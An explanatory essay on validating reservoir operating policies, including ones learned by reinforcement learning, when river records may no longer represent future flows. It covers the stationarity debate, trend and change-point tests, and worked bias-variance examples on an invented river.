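# Validating and monitoring learned control policies when past records stop representing the future: methods from hydrology

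## Reservoir rules, learned policies and what they take from the past

A reservoir operating policy is a rule for deciding how much water to release from a dam, based on what the operator can observe at the time, such as the lake level, the date, the recent inflow and sometimes a weather forecast. Engineers have traditionally derived these rules from records of past river flow. Researchers now also fit them by computer, repeatedly running a candidate rule through a simulated reservoir and adjusting it until its score stops improving. Both methods start from a record of past observations, and in both cases someone must decide whether to trust the resulting rule with a real river.

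Someone approving a policy that scored well on sixty years of data can conclude less about the next thirty than the length of the record suggests. The score measures performance under the inflows of those years and the demand the analyst assumed, by a chosen definition of success. If all of that carries over, the score is a fair estimate of future performance, though a rough one, because sixty years is a small sample of a variable river. If the river or its users are changing, the score may accurately describe performance under conditions that no longer exist.

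### Keeping water and keeping room for it

Reservoir operation rests on a piece of bookkeeping, the mass balance:

S(t+1) = S(t) + Q(t) − R(t) − L(t)

Here S(t) is the water in the lake at the start of period t, Q(t) is the inflow during that period, R(t) is the release and L(t) is the losses, mainly evaporation. A lake that starts the year with 500 million cubic metres, receives 700, releases 900 and loses 20 ends the year with 280. When the lake is full, operators cannot store further inflow, and it leaves by the spillway. *Fill-and-Spill* (Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi, 2024), a study of Folsom Reservoir in California, includes this spill as a separate term.

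The operator controls only the release, and people want incompatible things from it. A town below the dam wants empty space in the reservoir to catch the next flood, while farmers and water utilities want the lake full before the dry season. Folsom Lake, which supplies farms and cities, holds 966 thousand acre-feet (about 1,190 million cubic metres). Its flood rule keeps as much as 575 thousand acre-feet of that, roughly 60 per cent, empty in the wet season.

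The usual compromise is a rule curve, also called a guide curve, which sets how high operators may ordinarily hold the lake on each date. Lake Mendocino, a smaller reservoir in northern California, has a typical one. *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* (Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues, 2020) gives its limits as 68,400 acre-feet in winter and 111,000 in summer (about 84 and 137 million cubic metres). The curve uses the date instead of a forecast. Because about 93 per cent of the basin's precipitation falls between October and May, it reserves space for floodwater throughout the winter, whether or not a storm is coming.

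That loses water in dry years. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025) quotes Nick Malasavage of the US Army Corps of Engineers, which owns the dam, on the old requirement to make room for the next storm "regardless of the upcoming weather". According to the same article, the flood schedules had not changed for 66 years. Lake Mendocino is not unusual. Forbis and Ly (2025), in *Application of forecast‐informed reservoir operations at US Army Corps of Engineers dams*, note that the Corps's operating manuals can be decades old and may not account for changes in the dams' watersheds.

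Forecast-informed reservoir operation replaces some calendar-based rules with decisions based on weather forecasts. Operators hold extra water when no storm is forecast and release it before one arrives. How much warning they need depends on how quickly the dam can release the water and how far it must travel downstream. According to Talbot and Yeates (2026) in *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, the extra water at Lake Mendocino takes two days to release and another one to three days to pass Guerneville, a flood-prone town downstream, so forecasts need to be good three to five days ahead. In October 2025 the Corps approved its first manual based on this approach. The manual gives operators discretion over an additional 11,650 acre-feet of the flood space. In a trial during 2020, a very dry year, the approach left 19 per cent more water in the lake at the end of winter.

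Using forecasts still means relying on the past, because anyone deciding how much margin to leave works from the errors of earlier forecasts. Those errors vary a good deal by place. Talbot and Yeates map the highest rainfall-forecast skill over the American West, where mountains and atmospheric rivers (long plumes of ocean moisture) shape the storms, and lower skill over the central and southeastern states, where convection and tropical weather matter more. A margin sized for one pattern of error may be too thin for another, and a change in the storms could alter the pattern even at the same dam.

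### How a computer fits a policy

Herman, Quinn and colleagues (2020), in *Climate Adaptation as a Control Problem*, set out the general form. A policy is a function π that turns the information available at time t into an action:

a(t) = π(I(t), θ)

The symbol θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers. A crude policy such as "release 40 per cent of storage plus half of last month's inflow" has two of them, 0.4 and 0.5; a neural network may have many thousands. Policy search means looking for the θ that makes the expected total cost as small as possible:

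E[ J(1) + J(2) + … + J(H) ]

J(t) is the cost in period t, such as a water shortage or flood damage. H is the number of periods, and E is an average over possible inflow sequences. Herman and colleagues add a final cost that depends on the condition of the system at the end. Without it, a policy could score well by draining the lake in the last year.

In practice, the computer picks a θ, simulates the mass balance over a sequence of inflows, adds up the cost, then changes θ and tries again. Gradient-based methods fail when small changes in θ make the cost jump, so analysts often use evolutionary algorithms, which generate new candidates from the best of the previous batch. A policy reported as "optimal" is therefore the best the search could find among policies of the form the analyst chose, for the inflows the analyst supplied.

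Reinforcement learning has the same purpose. A program tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to raise the total reward over time. Herman and colleagues say that much of the policy search in water resources may already be regarded as reinforcement learning. Nearly all the trial and error has to happen in a simulator, which models the river, reservoir and demand. *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (2026), a study of 14 sea gates on the Danish west coast, explains that a program can learn from bad operation on the real system only by operating that system badly. The study's controller therefore learns in a simulated copy of the sea and the fjord. It also keeps learning in service, which raises separate questions about when a policy should update.

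### Where the past enters

A hydropower study from Ecuador shows how much historical data a learned policy can need. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for complex hydropower management*, Campo Carrera and Udias (2025) trained policies to run the Baba plant hour by hour, setting two turbines and a gate that passes water to a larger reservoir. Nobody had measured inflow to Baba directly, so they calculated it from changes in storage and measured outflows for 2015 to 2024. Because that decade was too short for training, they added a synthetic hourly series labelled 1950 to 2015. They generated it by nearest-neighbour resampling, which finds moments in the data that resemble the current one and draws on what came next.

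They preferred this technique to an alternative because it better preserved the mean, variance and timing of the observed flows. That is appropriate if the river's behavior stays the same, but if the river is drying, decades of seemingly new training data will repeat the old averages. Resampling can reorder wet and dry spells, but it adds no information about a climate missing from the source data.

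Campo Carrera and Udias built the simulator by fitting a neural network to 70 per cent of the 2015–2024 operating data. They kept 30 per cent for validation and found a correlation of 0.994 between simulated and recorded energy output. They then tested the policies on inflows from the same decade, and the best policy earned 9.43 per cent more than the operators had. This is respectable evidence that the plant could have earned more in those ten years, but much weaker evidence about a decade with different inflows. They also warn that the simulator may depart from the real system under novel conditions.

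Demand is easier to overlook because it often enters as a single fixed curve. For Folsom, Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi took average daily releases from 1995 to 2016, excluded flood releases, smoothed the rest and used the result to represent demand. They acknowledge that real demand varies with climate and the economy, but defend the average as a reasonable simplification for an illustrative case. It is reasonable for that purpose, but a policy trained on this curve learns to meet demand as it was from 1995 to 2016.

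A policy also depends on the weights in its objective, which set how much one kind of failure counts against another. At Baba, the reward was electricity revenue minus penalties for high water, for running turbines outside their efficient range and for starting and stopping them too often. Campo Carrera and Udias concede that such weighting is subjective. It also affects the machinery. Their seven trained policies started the turbines between 0.44 and 1.09 times a day, compared with 0.36 under the human operators. Whether the extra revenue is worth the wear depends on power prices and repair costs, which can change even if the river's behaviour does not.

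### Stationarity and persistence

Relying on past records in these ways is safe if the river's flow is stationary. A random process is stationary when its joint probability distribution does not change with time, so the probabilities for any run of years are the same whenever the run begins. Individual years still differ, often widely. Monthly flows follow the seasons, so the idea applies most directly to annual totals. Hydrologists have argued since 2008 about whether they can still assume stationarity.

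Persistence is the tendency of wet years to follow wet years and dry years dry ones. One simple model of annual inflow holds both ideas:

Q(t) = μ + φ [Q(t−1) − μ] + e(t)

The long-run mean is μ, and e(t) is a random shock with mean zero. φ sets how much of last year's departure from the mean carries over into this year. At φ = 0, the years are independent. At φ = 0.3, if one year is 300 below the mean, the next is expected to be 90 below. As long as μ, φ and the distribution of the shocks stay fixed, with φ between 0 and 1, the process settles into a stationary one, but it will still produce runs of dry years that look like decline. If μ changes, the process no longer returns to the old mean.

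### Three kinds of drift, and one bad year

Structural drift is a slow, lasting change in a system's inputs, in its response to them, or in what people demand of it.

Snow is the clearest case of drifting inputs. Mountain snow stores winter precipitation and releases it in spring, about when a rule curve lets the lake fill. As winters warm, more of that water arrives as rain while the curve still requires empty space, and less arrives later to fill the lake. The annual total might not change, so a check on annual totals could miss the problem. Falconer (2026), in *How shrinking snowpack is reshaping America's hydropower*, reports that Tacoma Power, a utility in Washington state, held its reservoirs higher than usual in 2026 because forecasts pointed to a dry spring, even though it also needed room for another big storm. Its operations manager described winters getting wetter and springs drier,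 an experienced operator's impression that deserves a proper test.

People also change how much water reaches a reservoir. Diversions to Lake Mendocino through a tunnel from the neighbouring Eel River fell in 2006, and Jasperse and colleagues describe a significant loss of supply reliability since. An abrupt change like this is easier to date than a gradual one, but it makes a rule fitted to earlier records unreliable in the same way.

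Here, response drift means that the same rain produces less runoff, because warmer air takes more water out of soil and plants before it can reach the river. The Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026) puts the Colorado's natural flow (its flow without the effects of dams and diversions) 21 per cent below the twentieth-century average so far this century and 32 per cent below it over the last seven years. Earlier work by two of its contributors, Brad Udall and Jonathan Overpeck, had described rising temperatures and falling flows. Precipitation has now dropped sharply too, so the basin has both response drift and input drift. A dam operator watching only the inflow could not tell them apart. The distinction matters to whoever maintains the simulator, because a model that turns rain into runoff at the old rate will go wrong even with a perfect rainfall forecast.

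A reservoir's aims and the demand for its water change without leaving any trace in the river record. Besides the new forecast rules, Scripps Institution of Oceanography lists a 2011 revision of Lake Mendocino's manual that set minimum flows for downstream habitat, an aim that no inflow gauge would have shown. On the Colorado, Thompson (2026), in *Colorado River Experts*, points out that water consumption has risen and changed in character since the states signed their water-sharing compact in 1922. One response is to write rules that apply only for a short time. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) announces guidelines for the river's two largest reservoirs that cover only two years, within a ten-year framework.

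A single extreme year is not enough to show that the climate has shifted. The 2020 water year was the third driest in 127 years at Lake Mendocino, but every record of that length has a third-driest year. Jasperse and colleagues report that large storms account for 84 per cent of the variation in annual precipitation there, so a winter that misses a few of them will be very dry even in a stable climate. In 2026, the water stored in snow at one Sierra Nevada laboratory in California peaked on 25 February, against a median date of 23 April. That early peak is consistent with either a long-term shift or one unusual winter, and telling the two apart takes more years of records.

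### An invented river

In an example with round numbers, a river has 60 years of record, with a mean annual inflow of 1,000 million cubic metres and a standard deviation of 300 million. Annual inflows are independent and normally distributed. A water agency has promised its customers 900 million cubic metres a year. The example leaves out evaporation.

Even with no drift, the mean estimated from the record is uncertain. Its standard error is 300/√60, or about 39, which gives a 95 per cent interval from roughly 924 to 1,076. The agency's average margin over its promise appears to be 100 a year but could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 176.

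Suppose the true mean is exactly 1,000 when the policy enters service. It then either stays there or falls by 5 a year, starting with the first year of service, while the standard deviation stays at 300 in both cases. For each case, the table gives the chance that a year's inflow is below 900, not counting stored water.

| Year of service | Constant mean | Chance of inflow below 900 | Falling mean | Chance of inflow below 900 |
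|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 37% | 950 | 43% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 37% | 900 | 50% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 37% | 850 | 57% |

Over the thirty years, the falling river brings on average 2,325 million cubic metres less than the constant one, which is more than two years of inflow. The expected surplus over promised deliveries shrinks from 3,000 million cubic metres to 675 million. But the chance of a dry year, with inflow of 600 million cubic metres or less, is about one in eleven in any year on the constant river and still only about one in eight in the tenth year of decline.

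## The dispute over designing from past records

An engineer who designs from a flow record assumes stationarity, which Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) described informally as the idea that natural systems fluctuate within "an unchanging envelope of variability". In *Stationarity is dead*, published in *Science*, they argued that because of human-caused warming there is no longer reason to expect this envelope to stay the same, so water planners should stop assuming stationarity by default.

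Their case rests on physics more than on any one river's record. Warming affects snow and evaporation, lets the air hold more water vapour, and shifts the circulation that brings rain. These effects reach even rivers with no dam or city nearby. Hydrologists had dealt with other lasting changes before, such as a city spreading over farmland, but in those cases they can study the catchment and check their methods on others that have changed in the same way. In *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*, their reply to the critics, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) point out that nobody can do this for global warming, because there are no other globes to experiment on. That is a reason to distrust the old methods and also to be wary of the new ones, and the critics emphasised the second point.

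In a summary of the 2008 article, Milly and colleagues acknowledged that water planners knew about climate change but had kept their old methods because they found the projections vague and not credible. Milly and colleagues answered that science no longer supported this position. The world was then spending over half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure meant to last for decades. As recently as May 2007, the US Senate had rejected an amendment requiring the Army Corps of Engineers to use the best available climate science when planning its projects.

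### Slow swings that look like trends

The first line of reply concerned persistence. With φ at 0.3, as in the simple model given earlier, the effect of a dry year fades within a few years. Hydrologists have known for decades that some stationary processes have a much longer memory, with wet and dry spells of every length up to the length of the record and beyond. They call this long-term persistence, or Hurst-Kolmogorov behaviour. In a common model of it, the standard error of a mean taken over n years is

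σ / n^(1−H)

where σ is the standard deviation of a single year and H, the Hurst coefficient, is 0.5 for independent years and higher for persistent ones. For the invented river, with σ at 300 and 60 years of record, H = 0.5 gives the familiar 39 million cubic metres. H = 0.7 gives 88. Sixty years of such a river locate its mean about as well as twelve independent years would.

In *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015) take a synthetic series of 1,000 values generated by a stationary process and suppose that an analyst has seen only the first 150. Those values include a large rise at step 70 and a smaller drop at step 120. Common practice would fit a different mean to each of the three stretches, but these means do not help predict the other 850 values.

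Lins and Cohn (2011), in *Stationarity*, concluded that humility may matter more than physics when nobody understands a river's long-term behaviour. They suggested that a simple model with known flaws may then be better than a sophisticated one whose resemblance to reality is uncertain. Cohn and Lins (2005), in *Nature's style*, had already argued that an analyst can measure the size of a trend fairly easily, but that its statistical significance depends on what kind of natural variation the analyst assumes.

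Flood data gave some support to those who defended designing from past records. In *If Stationarity Dies, How Will We Know?*, the blogger jfleck (2009) drew attention to tests by Gabriele Villarini and colleagues on peak flows in 50 US rivers. Villarini's team found it "easier to proclaim the demise of stationarity of flood peaks than to prove" it.

Matalas (2012), in *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity*, added that engineers may be able to go on assuming stationarity for some time before it does harm, because reservoirs and canals have slack and operators can run them reliably under severe stress. Matalas also doubted that any trend could continue far into the future, and thought that a river might settle around a new average. The slack is real, but Matalas claimed it only for "relatively short periods of time". The falling river in the earlier example loses more than two years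 of inflow over thirty years, and a reservoir cannot cover that loss from storage that is never refilled.

Persistence is a good objection to inferring a trend from a declining record, but a weaker one to Milly and colleagues, who had not inferred the change from river records. Because of persistence, the record alone can seldom confirm or rule out a change.

### The demand for a known law of change

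Koutsoyiannis and Montanari went further, and their objection is partly about what "nonstationary" means. In a nonstationary process, some statistic, such as the mean, is a deterministic function of time. An analyst who claims nonstationarity should therefore be able to write that function down. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari require the analyst to derive the function by reasoning from causes and then validate it on data not used to build the model. A curve fitted to the record meets neither condition. Planned changes, such as a new dam or diversion, often qualify, and past urban growth does too if someone has measured how the paved area increased.

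If the function is unknown, they say, the analyst should treat the change as random and use a stationary model with a wider spread. They think it is dangerous to mistake random change for change with a known cause. A nonstationary model attributes some of the past variation to that cause and leaves less to chance, so if the cause is imaginary, the model understates the risk.

Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, treated the dispute as a problem of model selection. A model with a changing mean has more parameters to estimate from the same data. The extra parameters reduce bias, the systematic part of the error, if the mean really is changing, but they always increase variance, the part that comes from having a limited sample. The better model is the one with the smaller total error for the quantity engineers need. If the assumed change comes from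 an unreliable climate projection, both bias and variance can increase.

The problem is worse for extremes, because a record contains so few of them. In *Stationarity is undead*, Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) added confidence intervals to three published nonstationary flood analyses, of Little Sugar Creek in North Carolina, the Red River of the North, and Assunpink Creek in New Jersey. They found that choosing the form of the trend by fitting it to the data adds uncertainty, and that the resulting estimates of extreme floods may be no more credible than those from a stationary model. A badly chosen form can also produce physically inconsistent results. They stress that using such a model for design assumes the fitted pattern will hold for the life of the structure. Unless an analyst can identify a definite mechanism behind the trend, Serinaldi and Kilsby would keep the stationary model and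 state its uncertainty, allowing for persistence.

### The reply of 2015, and what remained in dispute

Milly and colleagues conceded that observations alone are rarely enough to reject stationarity once an analyst allows for long-term persistence, and that a nonstationary model has a larger estimation variance than a stationary one. They described climate models as biased, often inconsistent with one another and, for hydrology, "uncertain and insufficiently tested". They denied ever proposing to design from climate projections alone.

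Much of the remaining quarrel was verbal. The reply describes a river with the equation

Z(t) = a(t) + b(t) z(t)

where a and b are deterministic functions and z is random. For an invented river whose mean falls by 5 a year, a(t) is 1,000 − 5t, b is 300 and z is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation one. The noise z is stationary, but the inflow Z is not. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis had insisted that whatever a model of change fails to explain must be treated as stationary, and that stationarity is therefore "immortal". Milly and colleagues agree about z. They had declared the death of stationarity in quantities such as annual streamflow, which is Z. On this point the two sides were answering different questions.

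Milly and colleagues also argued that their critics contradicted themselves. Lins and Cohn, and Koutsoyiannis and Montanari, had all recommended allowing for more uncertainty about the future. If the spread of possible flows is wider in the future than in the record, Milly and colleagues said, then the probability distribution has changed over time, which is nonstationarity. This argument is only partly convincing, because a defender of stationarity can answer that the spread was always that wide and the record happened to cover a quiet period.

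The definition can mislead anyone building a reservoir policy. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis give the example of a process whose mean varies at random from one step to the next. The process is still stationary, and its variance is the variance of the mean plus the variance around the mean. If the invented river's mean varies in this way with a standard deviation of 100 million cubic metres, the standard deviation of a year's inflow rises only from 300 to about 316. If the river instead draws one mean at random and keeps it for thirty years, a single year's inflow has the same spread, but the standard deviation of the thirty-year total is about 3,420 million cubic metres instead of 1,730. Both models are stationary, but a policy trained on the first would meet far too few long shortages in training if the river behaved like the second.

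The substantive disagreement is over whether to act on projections that nobody has been able to verify. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis would use projections only if they are reliable. Milly and colleagues answer that reliability is a matter of degree, since even a model of urban runoff is imperfect, and that a process still operates even if models of it are poor. They would treat projections as samples of possible futures and estimate how wrong they tend to be, or use the more extreme ones to look for failures without assigning them probabilities. They also point to the risk of missing a real trend, which conventional tests do little to prevent. They argue that the effect of warming is growing, so a change too small to detect today may still matter within a dam's lifetime.

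They did not claim to have found the "suitable successor" to stationarity that they had called for in 2008. Past observations alone cannot supply the parameters of a nonstationary model, and climate projections cannot replace the observations. Dropping accepted tools for untested ones could lead to gross overdesign or catastrophic failure. A successor would have to combine physical models with statistics and be shown to work. One test they proposed is to run climate models with past greenhouse gas levels and compare the variance, persistence and mean of the results with those of accurate river records. This would partly provide the independent validation that Koutsoyiannis and Montanari asked for.

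### Bias and variance on the invented river

Suppose the invented river's 60-year record still has an average near 1,000 million cubic metres a year and a standard deviation of 300 million, but the underlying mean fell by 5 million each year, from about 1,148 million at the start of the record to about 852 million at the end. The agency has promised 900 million a year and, looking at the record's average, believes it has 100 million to spare. It is now about 48 million short in an average year.

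The plain average is centred on the middle of the record, 29.5 years before its last year, so its bias is 29.5 × 5, or 147.5. Its sampling error is 39. Together they give a root-mean-square error of

√(147.5² + 39²) ≈ 152

A straight line fitted to the record has no bias in this case, because the mean really did fall in a straight line. Its sampling error at the last year is

300 × √(1/60 + 29.5²/17,995) ≈ 77

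where 17,995 is the sum of the squared distances of the 60 years from their midpoint. So the trend halves the error if the river has been declining. If it has not, the average misses by 39 and the trend still misses by 77, which is the price of the extra parameter.

The two methods perform equally well when the true decline is about 2.2 a year. It follows from the formulas that this equals the standard error of the fitted slope. In a conventional significance test, an estimated slope is significant only if it is at least about twice its standard error. A decline can therefore be large enough to make the average the worse estimate without being statistically significant. The next section discusses this problem of power.

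If the river's inflow has either declined by 5 a year or not changed, the trend has a lower expected squared error than the average when the probability of decline is above one in five. Milly and colleagues would say that physics can be used to estimate this probability even when the record is inadequate. Persistence raises this threshold. If φ is 0.3 and the standard deviation of annual inflow is still 300, the errors on an unchanging river grow to about 52 for the average and 103 for the trend, and the probability of decline has to exceed about 36 per cent.

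The same arithmetic shows how accurate a climate projection must be to count as "reliable". Taking the rate of decline from a projection would work better than fitting it to the record if the projected rate had a typical error below 2.2 a year, or about 13 per cent of mean flow over the sixty years. Hydrologists can investigate whether projections for a particular river are that accurate, which seems a more useful question than whether stationarity is dead.

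A policy must also work in future years, so the agency has to decide whether to extend the trend. The table gives the root-mean-square error, in million cubic metres, of three estimates of the mean annual inflow thirty years after the record ends.

| What the river does | Plain average | Trend held at its final value | Trend extended 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 39 | 77 | 139 |
| Falls by 5 a year during the record, then stops | 152 | 77 | 204 |
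| Falls by 5 a year throughout | 300 | 168 | 139 |

Extending the trend line is the best choice only if the decline continues. It is the worst if the decline stops or never happened, which is the danger Serinaldi and Kilsby describe. Holding the trend at its final value is never the worst choice in the table. These figures also give equal weight to errors in both directions, but the agency's customers would not. If the agency overestimates the river's flow, it can't deliver all the water it promised, while if it underestimates the flow, it leaves water unsold or builds a larger dam than it needed.

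### What each side would have a policy train on

Neither camp would be satisfied with a policy trained by replaying the record. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari would first "stationarize" the record by correcting the older data for known, lasting changes. For example, an analyst at Lake Mendocino could recalculate the years before 2006 as if the diversion from the Eel River had always been at its later, lower level. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari would then fit a stationary model with persistence and use it to generate sequences, including droughts longer than any on record. The resampling used for the Baba plant would not meet this standard either.

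They also distinguish between short and long horizons, which matters for a policy that someone will review in a few years. Their long-term forecast uses the overall mean and the full variance, while their short-term forecast uses the recent local average and a smaller variance, because flow in a persistent river tends to stay near its recent level. A stationary model can therefore predict that a dry decade will follow another, but unlike a trend model, it predicts that the river will eventually recover.

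Training based on the argument of Milly and colleagues would add a climate effect that grows over time, by an uncertain amount, to the natural variation in each sequence. If most projections for the basin point towards drying, most of the training sequences would too, and the policy would learn to hold back more water. If those projections are wrong, the policy would ration water unnecessarily. Widening the spread around an unchanged mean prepares a policy for unusually wet or dry periods, but does not shift it towards the change expected from physics. Both sides want measurements to continue, since these will eventually make it possible to tell which side was right about a given river.

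### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The argument is still open. Awasthi, Archfield and Sankarasubramanian (2025), in *A generalized design flood estimation framework under stationary and non-stationary scenarios*, refer to an "ever-ongoing debate". The US Geological Survey (USGS), in *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis Using Regression in the North-Central United States* (2025), finds little agreement on which nonstationary method to use, or on whether to use one at all. Bulletin 17C, the federal guidelines for estimating floods, gives no instructions on the subject, though another USGS publication notes that it calls for more studies.

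The 2025 USGS study used a fairly simple method to adjust design floods for changing conditions. Analysts usually fit a probability curve to the logarithms of each year's highest flow and read off the design flood, often the flow that the river has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding in any year. The USGS used regression to relate the peaks to time, or to annual precipitation, temperature or snowfall, and then computed the curve for conditions in 2020. It began with 153 gauges in nine states, each with at least 50 years of data. The regression on time met its statistical assumptions at 137 gauges, and the regression on a climate variable did so at 98. Where both did, they gave similar results. The adjusted 1 per cent flood was mostly higher than the unadjusted one in Minnesota, Iowa and Illinois, and mostly lower in Montana and Wisconsin.

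This shows that the method is workable across a large region, which is what the study set out to learn. It is weaker evidence on whether the adjusted floods are more accurate. All 153 gauges were selected because they had a statistically significant trend or step, and selecting gauges this way tends to exaggerate the change. The USGS advises allowing for a change when it has a plausible cause and there is reason to expect it to continue, which is close to what Koutsoyiannis and Montanari asked for. The results do not replace the states' published flood estimates.

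Even with a curve adjusted for 2020, a designer must decide what a "1 per cent flood" means for a bridge that will stand until 2070. If the chance of exceeding some flow stays at 1 per cent a year, the chance of exceeding it at least once in thirty years is 26 per cent. If the annual chance rises steadily from 1 to 2 per cent over those thirty years, that becomes about 36 per cent. Awasthi and colleagues derive a formula for a single design flood covering the whole planning period. It requires a projection of how flood statistics will change over that period, and it reduces to the ordinary stationary estimate when nothing is changing. Among 40 US basins, they found the largest departures from stationarity in arid ones.

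Another approach, which Sergiy Vorogushyn describes in EGU's *Doing flood frequency hydrology in a non-stationary climate*, simulates floods using a weather generator. The generator takes large-scale air circulation and regional temperature from a climate model, which simulates them more reliably than it simulates local rain. It produces thousands of years of daily weather for one future climate, and a hydrological model simulates the resulting floods. The method treats the climate as stationary within each future period and takes the differences between periods from the climate model, so it combines ideas from both sides of the dispute. The same weather sequences could train a reservoir policy. Their length removes most of the sampling error but none of the climate model's error, and Vorogushyn says the method's robustness needs further evaluation.

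National rainfall standards are moving more slowly. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, is preparing Atlas 15 to replace Atlas 14, which assumes stationarity. It planned one volume of present-day estimates that allow for observed trends and a second with projections to 2100. The Daily Herald reported that work on the projections had been on hold for months after the Commerce Secretary ordered a review. According to a NOAA presentation by Smith (2025), the full release will have a single volume, of present-day estimates, although the agency's information page still describes two. Like the USGS method, a single volume would adjust for the change so far without projecting further change, which is the approach in the middle column of the table above. NOAA's *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026) shows that staff were still updating Atlas 14 for the East Coast in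 the spring of 2026.

For reservoir operation, the most relevant document is the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers bulletin *Incorporating Resilience to Nonstationary Hydrometeorological Conditions in USACE Civil Works Studies*, issued in January 2026. It requires most projects that assume stationarity to examine that assumption, including new dam operating manuals and significant updates to old ones. Routine operations and other decisions covering less than ten years are exempt. The basic assessment, Tier 1, reviews the literature, tests the records for trends and step changes, looks at climate model output and rates the risks. But it "cannot alter the numerical inputs" to hydrological, reservoir or economic models. Changing those inputs requires a Tier 2 study based on modelled future conditions, and the Corps's specialists in this field must first approve its scope. The Corps expects Tier 1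 to be enough for most projects. An engineer revising a manual may therefore report that the river is probably drying but still have to run the reservoir model on inflows that don't reflect the drying.

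## Testing whether the record has already changed

The Corps's Tier 1 assessment includes tests of river records for trends and step changes. Analysts can run these tests in minutes to judge whether earlier and later years differ by more than chance would usually produce on an unchanging river. A significant result is a good reason not to train a policy on the record as it stands. A non-significant result is much less informative, because a slow decline on a variable river can go on for decades before a standard test is likely to detect it.

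### Checking the measurements and choosing what to test

*Nonstationary weather and water extremes* (Slater, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) sets out an order of work in which an analyst checks the data, then tests for change, then looks for causes. The data check matters because a test can't distinguish a drying river from a faulty gauge. Most gauges record the water level, which hydrologists convert to flow using a rating curve fitted to occasional direct measurements. If the riverbed erodes or someone moves the gauge, the old curve gives wrong flows from then on. On the invented river, a gauge that began reading 10 per cent low would reduce the apparent inflow by 100 million cubic metres a year, the same drop that would build up over twenty years if inflow fell by 5 million cubic metres each year.

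The analyst also needs the dates of upstream dams, diversions and large new withdrawals. The analyst corrects the earlier years for these, as with the Eel River diversion, and then tests the corrected record. Otherwise the test may only detect a known change.

For a reservoir that depends on snow, testing annual inflow isn't enough, because the seasonal timing of flow can also change. Frontiers Planet Prize's *Human-induced Warming Disrupts Seasonal Flow of Rivers* describes a study of 10,120 gauges from 1965 to 2014, in which about 21 per cent showed a significant change in how flow varied over the months. Two-thirds of those changes were unrelated to a trend in the annual mean. A simple measure of timing is the date by which half the year's water has passed the gauge. For floods, Slater and colleagues recommend counting how often the river exceeds a high threshold, because this uses more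 of the data than the single largest flow of each year.

Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. Four independent tests at the 5 per cent level will produce at least one false alarm about 19 per cent of the time on an unchanging river. Choosing the start and end dates after seeing the data also makes false alarms more likely, since a thirty-year decline may be a temporary dip in a hundred-year record. The analyst should therefore decide which quantities to test, and over which dates, before looking at the data.

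### What the tests compare

Regression fits a straight line through the annual inflows. The analyst then compares the line's slope with its standard error, which measures how far chance alone typically moves the slope. In a one-sided test for decline at the 5 per cent level, the analyst declares a trend if the slope is more than about 1.65 standard errors below zero, which happens one time in twenty on an unchanging river.

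The Mann-Kendall test compares every year with every later year and counts how often the later one has lower flow. Sixty years make 1,770 pairs. With no trend, the later year is lower in about half of them, and a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level detects a decline when the share reaches about 57 per cent. The test uses only the order of the flows, so the size of an enormous flood doesn't affect the result beyond making that year rank highest. Regression is slightly better when the flows are normally distributed, but Mann-Kendall is usually safer when they are not.

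Pettitt's test checks a record for a step change. It splits the record at each year in turn, compares every value before the split with every value after it, and selects the split with the greatest imbalance between increases and decreases. A split in the middle of a 60-year record gives 900 pairs, and about 70 per cent of them must change in the same direction for a significant result at the two-sided 5 per cent level. The threshold is higher than for a single split because the test covers every possible date. If the analyst already knows the date from the records of a dam or diversion, an ordinary rank test of that one split requires only about 65 per cent.

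Trends and steps are easy to confuse. If the invented river's flow falls by 5 million cubic metres a year for sixty years, its first thirty years average 150 million more than its last thirty. A one-sided comparison of the two halves would give a significant difference about 62 per cent of the time, even though there was no step. Gudmundsson, Brunner and colleagues (2026), in *Past and future change in global river flows*, warn that many tools cannot clearly separate trends from steps. They cite an estimate that just under 20 per cent of the world's river flow series contain strong evidence of a change point, but it is unclear how many of these changes were sudden. Change points often occur at similar times across a region, which suggests a shared cause, such as a long drought, more than a local dam.

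Whether the record contains a real step or a gradual decline matters for training. If the step is real, the years since then describe the present river, and the older ones need correcting. If the decline was gradual, even the years after the apparent step are partly out of date.

### Correcting for persistence

In their basic forms, these tests assume that the years are independent. If the persistence parameter φ is 0.3, the standard error of the slope grows by a factor of about

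√[(1 + φ) / (1 − φ)] = 1.36

An analyst who ignores the correlation between neighbouring years will report a decline on an unchanging river about 11 per cent of the time instead of 5. One correction is to use the larger standard error. Another, called prewhitening, subtracts φ times the previous year's inflow from each year's inflow and tests the remainder for a trend. Either way, the analyst should estimate φ after removing the fitted trend line, because a trend also makes neighbouring years resemble each other.

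Long-term persistence is a bigger problem. With a Hurst coefficient of 0.7, the uncorrected test gives a false alarm about 16 per cent of the time. Sixty years of data is a short record for estimating that coefficient.

### How often a real decline goes undetected

Correcting for persistence reduces false alarms, but it also makes real changes harder to find. Vogel, Rosner and Kirshen (2013), in *Likelihood of societal preparedness for global change*, complain that thousands of studies report whether a trend is significant while giving little or no attention to power, the probability that a test detects a change that is really there. They give a formula for regression. Written for a normal distribution, which is accurate enough for records of thirty years or more, it is

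power ≈ P( Z > 1.65 − δ√n ), with δ = ρ / √(1 − ρ²)

Z is a standard normal variable, n is the number of years, and ρ is the correlation between inflow and time, with a positive sign when the trend is in the direction being tested. Power therefore depends on the length of the record and how much of the variation in inflow the trend explains.

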